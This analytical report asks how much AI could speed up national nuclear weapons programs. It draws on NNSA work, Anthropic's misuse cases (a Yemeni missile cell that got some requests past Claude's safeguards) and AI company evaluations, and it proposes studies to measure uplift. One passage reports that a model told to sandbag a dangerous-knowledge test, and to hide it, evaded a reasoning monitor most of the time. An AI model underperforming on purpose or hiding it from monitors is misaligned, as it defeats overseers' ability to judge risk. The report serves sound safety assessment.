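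The laboratories attribute only the Aires Tide figure to AI, and that figure is not for a weapon. The two results for actual weapons have other explanations, although AI may have played some part in them. Williams credits the early B61-13 to clear instructions from managers, and he blames the slow pace of older programs on a "stewardship mindset" rather than on the abilities of the staff.

Even if NNSA meets its goal, it will be hard to tell whether AI was responsible. If a change in management can save almost a year on one bomb, a new weapon that arrives in five years will not by itself be evidence that AI saved the other five years.

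The formula for overall speed-up gives a sense of how ambitious the goal is. Suppose AI made every task it affected five times faster, about the same as Sandia's figure for Aires Tide. To halve the whole schedule, p would have to satisfy

1 / ((1 − p) + p/5) = 2

which gives p = 0.625. AI would have to speed up tasks that account for almost two-thirds of the schedule by that much. If it affected only a quarter of the schedule, a ten-year program would still take eight years.

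Production is the main reason to doubt that AI can affect so much of the work. In his April *Testimony Statement* (2026) to a House subcommittee, Williams said NNSA's production system "lacks both the capability and capacity" to meet its expanded needs in time. He blamed decades of underinvestment, as well as delays and cost overruns on large projects. Most of the remedies he described for plutonium, uranium and lithium were new buildings, equipment and contracts. A new uranium plant was about 79 percent complete.

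The United States has computers and test data, but it is still waiting for plants to produce warhead parts. This supports Allison and Herzog's view that production times shrink much less than design times. The comparison with a new nuclear state is imperfect, though, because American plants have to meet strict safety rules and make parts for sophisticated warheads, whereas a government in a hurry to build one crude bomb might accept lower standards.

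NNSA makes many other claims about AI, but few come with numbers. The Energy Department's *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE* states that AI surrogates are "dramatically" speeding up simulations, but gives no figure. It also says that AI-enhanced manufacturing and certification might greatly reduce the time needed to field a new weapon, though this has not yet been shown. In Sandia Lab News (2026), the engineer Catherine Appleby describes a plan to use AI-enabled tools to track parts from the first requirements through production and testing.

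Some smaller projects have gone further. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL*, researchers built a camera system that uses AI to inspect 3D-printed parts layer by layer, and demonstrated it on a component too big for the usual scanner. Another team built AI agents that set up, run and troubleshoot simulation software under human supervision. These tools could save many hours of skilled work, but Livermore does not report how much sooner a weapon would be ready as a result.

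Officials also have reasons to be optimistic in public about their own organizations' work, though their figures may still be right. Williams was asking Congress for $32.8 billion when he testified, and Sandia published its account of Aires Tide to promote a display on the National Mall in Washington.

### What another country would lack

Los Alamos National Laboratory says its weapons simulation program provides advanced computers, physics and engineering codes, physical data and "uniquely qualified staff". A new nuclear state could buy some computers and run a capable AI model on them, but it would find the other three much harder to get.

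NNSA's budget request shows that simulation is only part of the work. For the next fiscal year, the agency has requested $910 million for simulation and computing, $914 million for fusion research, which recreates some of the extreme temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion, and $1.5 billion for a program that assesses the stockpile through experiments. Together, the two experimental programs would cost more than two and a half times as much as the simulation program.

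American scientists can use records of past nuclear tests and their experimental facilities to check whether an AI model has gone wrong. Livermore's National Ignition Facility, the world's most energetic laser, helps recreate the conditions that nuclear weapons undergo, according to a speaker quoted by AFCEA. At Los Alamos, giant X-ray machines make high-speed films of mock weapon materials imploding. NNSA is building two more experimental sites in Nevada.

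Experienced staff are also important because they may notice an implausible answer before anyone spends money on it. But even a country with nuclear weapons can lose know-how. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?* describes a June 2026 meeting where a main theme was NNSA's effort to rebuild production abilities it largely lost after the Cold War. Leaders at the meeting hoped AI and advanced manufacturing would make this faster and cheaper. Whether they succeed will be useful evidence about AI and tacit knowledge, although NNSA still has records and some experienced people to learn from.

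Another country could copy the methods behind Aires Tide more easily. Aerospace companies already simulate heat and stress and 3D-print metal parts, and many engineers outside weapons programs know how to do both. AI models have also improved a great deal since o3. A threshold state with a good aerospace industry might get much of the same benefit when designing a missile or the casing around a warhead. Williams told Congress that non-nuclear components make up the overwhelming majority of a nuclear weapon, so these methods could help with a lot of the engineering, though not with the nuclear parts.

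All of these results are American. Britain, France, Russia and China also have test records and experienced laboratories, so they are better placed than a newcomer to achieve something similar, but this is inferred from their resources, not from evidence of how they use AI. Williams also told Congress that, according to State Department reporting, China has secretly conducted explosive nuclear tests. If that is true, China may be collecting the kind of data that Long thought would let it use AI to advance its designs quickly. The accusation comes from a rival government, and Williams did not say in the testimony what data China might have gained.

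### The missile group in northern Yemen

The clearest public example of AI doing engineering work in a weapons program comes from a group with far fewer resources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Such a glider travels at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way to its target.

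The group used Claude in place of human software engineers to write software that steers and stabilizes the vehicles and to run flight simulations. The members managed several copies of Claude like a small team, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all.

The group got as far as firing a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours members asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever put a working weapon into service. It banned their accounts and shared what it knew with governments and other companies, but by then the group had built its own simulation tools, which work without Claude.

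Anthropic saw only the part of the program that used its models. It is unclear whether the rocket failed because of its software, its hardware or a mistake at the launch site, or how far the long-range missile had progressed beyond calculations and code. Most important for estimating how much AI helped, nobody outside the group knows how long the work would have taken without it, or whether the group could have hired programmers instead.

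The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Using AI for Weapons Development*, expects more cases like this because AI makes expertise available to more people. Clive Robinson, a commenter on the post, objected that second-year university students build similar guidance systems as group projects. If he is right, Claude gave the group skills that were already fairly common. His objection is reasonable for a small guided rocket but much less convincing for a multi-stage missile with a range of 2,000 kilometers.

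Anthropic says that the weapons developers in its report used Claude for hardware they already had and knew how to work with. The case of the group in Yemen therefore shows that people with some of the necessary skills could use AI to fill a gap in their team, but not that AI can turn beginners into missile engineers. A government would use AI in much the same way, since a state program would also start with engineers and equipment but lack particular staff.

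Anthropic found no use of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, by the group or in any of the other weapons cases. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said in an interview reported in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that models from a year earlier would have been worse at optimizing missile or drone software. A better model could do more of the programming, but the group would still have to build and test the missiles.

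### Military users in China and Russia

Anthropic also describes three cases in China and two in Russia. They show other ways people in weapons development use AI, though none is about nuclear weapons.

A user Anthropic linked to Chinese military research institutions had Claude write about 16 software modules for jamming enemy radar and planning attacks on air defenses. Another user in China, probably associated with a defense manufacturer, had Claude write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system that intercepts torpedoes, and criticize each draft as a hostile reviewer. A third user had Claude collect public information about a foreign directed-energy weapon and its suppliers.

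A small freelance team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, and tested the software in simulation and on real circuit boards. Separately, a purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft documents for buying goods with both civilian and military uses.

A nuclear weapons program also needs people for most of these jobs, so the cases support the argument that AI can replace some of its ordinary labor. They don't show how much time that would save.

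The cases also bear on Bajema and Zarka's question of why a proliferator would bother with AI, and on whether secretive organizations would use a foreign company's models. Some military researchers evidently thought the help was worth the risk. Anthropic also reviewed a month of activity it linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so they mainly show that scientists in those countries want to use American models.

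Nuclear programs are usually more secretive than the work Anthropic describes, and their managers may be stricter. These programs can instead run a model on their own network, as the user who wrote the radar-jamming software did while also using Claude.

### From missile software to a nuclear weapon

Together, the cases of the American laboratories and the group in Yemen are good evidence that AI can do useful engineering work on delivery systems and their test vehicles. Such work could help a government that has a warhead but no reliable missile to carry it.

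However, better missiles would not help a country build its first warhead sooner. Iran already has ballistic missiles, and a country starting from little could develop missiles while it built an enrichment plant.

AI's success with guidance software, like its success with drones, is weak evidence that it could help develop warheads, because warheads are harder to test. The group in Yemen could fire a rocket and learn within hours that it had failed, but a nuclear test would probably reveal a secret program.

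Producing fissile material is even further removed from these cases. An enrichment plant needs control software, and the Yemen case suggests that AI could write much of it, but that is an inference from missile software. Neither NNSA's results nor Anthropic's weapons cases measure how much sooner AI would let a country produce enough material for a bomb.

Anthropic sorts the misuse in its report into seven categories, and nuclear weapons are not one of them. This is only weak evidence that weapons programs aren't using AI, because the company says it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and it can see only what people do with its own models. A government careful enough to build a secret enrichment plant would probably run AI on its own computers, where no AI company could observe it.

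## Tests of AI models on nuclear weapons knowledge

Researchers can test AI models directly, even when outsiders can't see how a government uses them. AI companies publish many such test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Cards from September 2026 contain very little about nuclear weapons. The US government has tested models' knowledge of nuclear weapons using classified information that companies lack, but it keeps the results secret.

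### What AI companies have published

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked outside experts to look for the model's dangers by trying to get harmful help from it, a practice called red-teaming. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The experts researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines, and finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours. OpenAI concluded that the model could change the information available to proliferators, but that access to it was not enough for them to get a weapon.

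OpenAI expected this information to be most useful to individuals and non-state actors without scientific training. Saving a few hours of reading matters little to a state program that takes years and employs people who already know the literature. The model is also far weaker than current ones, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

In February 2025, OpenAI gave two sets of nuclear questions to deep research, a system that searches the web and writes long reports. One set had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly about topics relevant to nonproliferation. The other asked for expert and tacit knowledge that was unclassified but potentially sensitive. OpenAI's *Deep research* system card concluded that the model "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear or radiological weapons.

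OpenAI added that this conclusion was "limited by what we can test". It had used no classified information, so it could not assess some steps in weapons development, and it said a full evaluation would need the US Department of Energy's involvement. It also noted that fissile material and the plants to make it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. These barriers are a good reason to think a terrorist group would fail even with a better model, but they are less of an obstacle for a government that already runs an enrichment plant.

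Two months later, OpenAI changed how it decides which dangers to test for. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked" categories, for which the company tests its models and prepares safeguards: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Nuclear and radiological weapons are only a "research" category, for which OpenAI promises to study the threat, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible.

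OpenAI requires a tracked risk to meet five criteria, including that researchers can measure it and that the harm is "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI does not specify which criteria nuclear weapons fail. Using AI to help another government build them two years sooner would be dangerous, but it would fit the "net new" criterion poorly because ten governments have already built nuclear weapons without modern AI, including South Africa's, which later dismantled them.

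OpenAI's definition of the nuclear category fits states better. It covers a model that could "significantly accelerate the development of or access to a nuclear threat" without anyone detecting the work. It does not mention novices, and it combines speed with secrecy, the two gains at the center of the debate about states. However, OpenAI has not published a test that measures this danger.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) rates the model in the three risk categories the company tracks but gives it no nuclear rating. Astra reached Critical, the highest danger level, for cyberattacks and High, the next level down, for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union, does include nuclear weapons among the risks the company assesses, so OpenAI may do nuclear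 assessments that it doesn't publish.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published two days earlier, has a long section on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear weapons. The two are the same model, but one has stricter safeguards than the other.

Other companies have published little that would fill the gap. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, and cited strong nonproliferation regimes as a reason to consider the risk of malicious use generally low. A government seeking a bomb would be trying to evade or leave those regimes, so their strength is poor evidence that the risk from state programs is low. Google's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 based its danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on how much a model helps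 actors with low to medium resources, which leaves out the best-resourced states.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts, has a section on biological and chemical weapons but none on nuclear weapons.

### Secret tests by governments

Anthropic and NNSA began working together in April 2024. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* explains that a private company can't easily assess nuclear risks on its own because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive. Anthropic therefore installed Claude on a top-secret system, where people who know the classified answers could question the model freely.

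Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported on the tests in November 2024. NNSA has continued them. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that the agency has been testing successive Claude models in its own secure cloud and giving the company feedback. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* quotes the interview.

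Firstpost reported that Anthropic had disclosed no findings when the tests became public, but intended to share results with scientific laboratories and other organizations. The company's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, stated that Anthropic did not run its own tests of the model's nuclear weapons knowledge and did not publish NNSA's results. NNSA gave even Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance.

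NNSA has the knowledge to assess whether a model would help a state's nuclear weapons program, but it is unclear whether the agency has tried. Favaro described the aim of the tests as finding out whether AI models could "create or exacerbate nuclear risks", which could mean risks from terrorists, new nuclear states or existing ones.

NNSA, its laboratories and Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with Claude into worrying and harmless ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it is meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports 96 percent accuracy in preliminary testing, the only number the partnership has made public.

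FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* adds that the testers used more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, to protect users' privacy. The 96 percent figure measures how well the classifier recognizes a suspicious conversation, not how much Claude knows or how much its answers would help. The decision to build the tool is only weak evidence that NNSA found a serious danger, since both partners might have wanted it as a precaution.

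Other government bodies have tested models but have published little about nuclear weapons. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release, Axios reported. That October, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the institute's results in OpenAI's system card are about whether people can monitor the model's reasoning.

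In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson argue that a fixation on lone attackers with a virus leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They write that companies lack classified intelligence, while governments lack data on suspicious users and a full understanding of what the models can do. They want teams of people from companies and governments who have the necessary security clearances.

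The essay's detailed examples are about chemical weapons and explosives, so it is not evidence that AI helps states build nuclear weapons. But it does explain why so few people have checked whether it does. The NNSA partnership is close to what the essay proposes, and its secrecy shows one drawback, which is that joint teams might learn a great deal without outsiders finding out.

### The Frontier Model Forum's workshops

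The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, tried to make progress without secret information. In 2025 it held online and in-person workshops with the Vienna Center, which published Bajema and Zarka's study. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) summarizes what the AI and nuclear specialists discussed.

The experts said at the outset that it was hard to assess the risk "without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information". The organizers avoided this problem by leaving out weapons development. They asked instead whether AI could help malicious people attack the civilian nuclear industry, and the nuclear specialists named two outcomes as the most severe:

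- thieves stealing enough material, in a suitable form, for a nuclear device
- saboteurs damaging a nuclear facility badly enough to harm people and the environment

Both are serious dangers, but neither describes the usual state program. A government that wants to divert uranium from its own plant already controls the guards, locks and operating records, so it does not have to break in. Its obstacles are inspectors, foreign intelligence agencies and difficult engineering, and the workshops did not examine how AI affects those.

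The experts thought AI could in theory help attackers piece together scattered public information, plan an attack or deceive staff. The forum calls these ideas preliminary, and its update reports no tests of them. The forum expects AI to speed up existing threats more than to create new ones.

Participants also explained why nuclear tests are harder to write than biological ones. Much of the information about nuclear site security is secret, so a company cannot easily decide which answers are dangerous or how much help is too much. It is also hard to find nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself. A malicious group's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, so the forum suggests strengthening security at nuclear sites may do more good than testing AI models.

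This conclusion is sensible for terrorists but does not apply to states. A threshold state may be close to having the material for a weapon but still lack knowledge, as US estimates suggested was the case for Iran before June 2025.

The forum proposes shared tests that contain no classified information. These would let companies compare their models, and they could cover theft and sabotage fairly well. For anything specific to weapons, they would have the same limit as OpenAI's question sets.

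### Why these tests say little about states

To measure how much AI would help a state's nuclear weapons program, researchers would need people with a state's skills and equipment, a realistic task, and a comparison group without AI. No published test of AI models on nuclear weapons knowledge has all three.

Most company thresholds concern help to novices. OpenAI treats a model as highly dangerous in biology if it meaningfully helps someone with a basic technical background create a known threat. Anthropic has a similar threshold for people with an undergraduate science degree. It also has a higher threshold, closer to a government's situation, which a model crosses if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The higher threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged in September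 that the model had not crossed it.

Anthropic's tests suggest that results for novices may not apply to experts. Its experts scored the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

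The model also made mistakes, such as scale errors of a factor of ten. People who knew how to challenge it caught these errors more often, while others tended to carry them forward. A skilled team might therefore make good use of a model that would mislead a beginner. But it might also gain less than a beginner would, because it may already know most of what the model can provide.

Anthropic has another threshold that mentions weapons more generally. It covers AI that could dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, AI and weapons development. In September Anthropic concluded that its model had not crossed this threshold, because the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

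In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Both judgments are about AI research. They show that a company can set a threshold for expert teams, but they are not direct evidence about a weapons laboratory.

Secrecy makes it difficult to grade models' answers. Checking an answer to an advanced design question requires a security clearance, and testers who have one usually cannot publish the result. If NNSA announced that a public model had answered a particular question correctly, anyone could ask the model that question and learn a secret. Publishing only an overall score would reveal less, but outsiders would also learn less about which parts of the work had become easier.

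Nobody can build a nuclear weapon to check an AI model's answers, either. Biologists can watch volunteers do harmless laboratory work that uses skills similar to those needed for a biological weapon, as Active Site did in its experiment with 153 novices. Weapon designers would have to rely on expert judgment and computer codes, which can show whether a design is credible but not whether a workshop in a state new to nuclear weapons could make the parts.

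Company tests also cover a particular model with the tools its testers gave it, while a state could combine AI with its own experts and data. The state could take an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and train it further on records from its plants. A test of the original model would not measure what the state gained from that training.

Refusals also make test scores harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on one set of biology questions, but it would have scored 90 percent if OpenAI had counted every refusal as a correct answer. The model's true ability lies between those figures. OpenAI describes its test results in general as a lower bound on what a model could do, since people may find better ways to use it.

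Finally, a test score does not measure how much time a model would save a weapons program. An experienced ministry could gain no time from a model that answers all 222 of OpenAI's nuclear engineering questions correctly. A weaker model could save another country a year if it happened to give the right fix for the fault holding up that country's plant.

### Expert teams on harmless engineering tasks

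Researchers could learn more without producing dangerous output by giving teams of experienced engineers a difficult civilian project and letting only half the teams use AI. For example, the teams might design a desalination plant and its control software, then find faults that the organizers planted in a small working version. The organizers would record how long each team took and how many serious mistakes it made.

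Anthropic has already run a similar test in biology. It paired each of five PhD-level biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Independent graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.

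The exercise suggests that AI can partly make up for a missing specialist, help that a government with good engineers but gaps in its expertise might want. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but every team had AI, so the exercise could not test this. The teams also produced plans without having to make them work. An engineering version would need a comparison group without AI and a physical task.

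It would also need enough teams. A standard formula gives a rough estimate:

teams in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln r)²

Here r is the time a typical team takes with AI divided by the time it takes without AI, and σ measures how much teams' times vary on a logarithmic scale. The two constants give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual level of statistical significance. If σ is 0.5, a fairly slow team takes about 1.65 times as long as a typical one, and the formula gives the following numbers.

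| Time saved with AI | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 354 |
| 25 percent | 48 |
| 50 percent | 9 |
| Two-thirds | 4 |

A study with 18 teams of five engineers could detect an effect if AI halved project time, but it would probably miss a saving of a quarter, which would be one year for a state that needs four years to build a weapon. The study would be more likely to detect a saving of that size if each team did two similar projects, one with AI and one without, because that would remove much of the variation between teams.

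The same method could test the argument about missing data. The organizers could measure how a new kind of bridge cable behaves under light and heavy loads, give the teams only the light-load measurements, and ask them to predict when the cable will break. If teams with AI predict the hidden results much better than teams without it, a lack of test data may be a smaller handicap than Long and others believe. If their predictions are more precise but just as wrong, that would support Long's argument.

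The organizers could also count the people and outside suppliers each team needs, which would give some evidence about concealment as well as speed.

Such a study would measure how much AI helps skilled people with demanding engineering, including work they had not done before, but not how much it helps them handle plutonium or judge a warhead design. How well the results applied to weapons work would depend on how closely the civilian project resembled it. Civilian engineering also has a much larger public literature, so the study might overestimate AI's value for the secret parts of a program. The estimate would be more reliable for control software and plant maintenance, where civilian and weapons tasks are nearly the same.

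### A classified rerun of the Livermore experiment

A weapons laboratory could directly test whether AI helps with weapon design by repeating the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. Small teams of physicists without secret knowledge would again try to produce a credible design from published literature, but half the teams would have AI. All the teams would work on isolated classified computers, and experienced designers would judge the results without knowing which teams had used AI.

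A comparison group without AI is essential because far more information is public now than in 1964, and computers are far better. A team today might finish much faster than the original one even without AI. Comparing a team using AI with the 1967 result would attribute all of that progress to AI.

If the teams varied as much as in the earlier calculation, the laboratory would need about four teams in each group to detect a two-thirds reduction in person-years. If teams without AI needed about three person-years each, like the original team, and teams with AI needed one, the experiment would take 16 person-years in total. That is modest for an agency spending $600 million on AI this year. Detecting a smaller reduction would take many more physicists, and the laboratory might struggle to find enough willing to spend years on work they could never publish.

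The laboratory could publish how long each group took, how many teams succeeded, and how many serious errors the reviewers found, without describing any design. Reviewers blacked out even the main conclusions of the original report. The laboratory should commit to publishing these findings before the work begins, because if an agency released only reassuring results, readers would be left to guess what it had withheld. Officials would still have to weigh the value of publishing an alarming result against the risk that it would encourage other governments to try.

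A rerun would provide the first direct evidence of how much AI helps capable physicists design a first weapon. If the laboratory recruited people with a range of abilities, the rerun would also show whether AI helps less able teams more.

The experiment would provide no evidence about making fissile material and little about fabricating parts. Even a large saving would matter only to a country whose program was held up by the lack of a design. The participants would also lack the stolen documents, foreign advisers or test data that some governments might have, so the result could understate how much AI would help those states.

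NNSA could study practical skill separately, as part of its effort to rebuild lost production abilities. It could give some new technicians an AI assistant, train others in the usual way, and compare how soon each group produced acceptable parts. This would provide unusually good evidence about tacit knowledge, but the technicians would have experienced colleagues nearby and an assistant trained on decades of records. A new nuclear state would have neither.

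### Repeated baselines

Bajema and Zarka recommend that researchers establish a baseline for the weapons-related abilities of many AI models and then test new models frequently. This is the easiest of the three proposals to carry out, because it needs no new laboratories or large groups of volunteers. It would also update the public results, which are old. OpenAI's conclusion about deep research dates from February 2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

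A useful baseline would include open-weight models, since a secretive government is most likely to run those. Repeated tests would measure the delay between an ability first appearing in a restricted commercial model and appearing in one that anyone can download. Governments could use that delay to estimate how much time they have to respond.

The test questions would have to stay secret. OpenAI warns that a model that can browse the internet may find the answers to a published test, which would make its score meaningless as a measure of reasoning. People would also have to take the test, to show whether a model's score is good. On one set of virology questions, for instance, 36 experts averaged 22 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 56 percent.

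A government could keep a second set of classified questions and publish only the trend, such as whether the newest models score higher than last year's and by how much. This would reveal little about any particular answer. The testers would have to keep adding harder questions, because a test stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests of practical biology skills for this reason.

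Testers also need to know whether a model is deliberately underperforming. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. The model was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

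Baselines would show how fast AI's nuclear knowledge is growing and which models have it. They would not measure uplift on their own, although Bajema and Zarka use that word. Measuring uplift would also require comparing people working with and without the models. A sharp rise in scores would be most useful as a signal to repeat the slower, more expensive experiments with expert teams.
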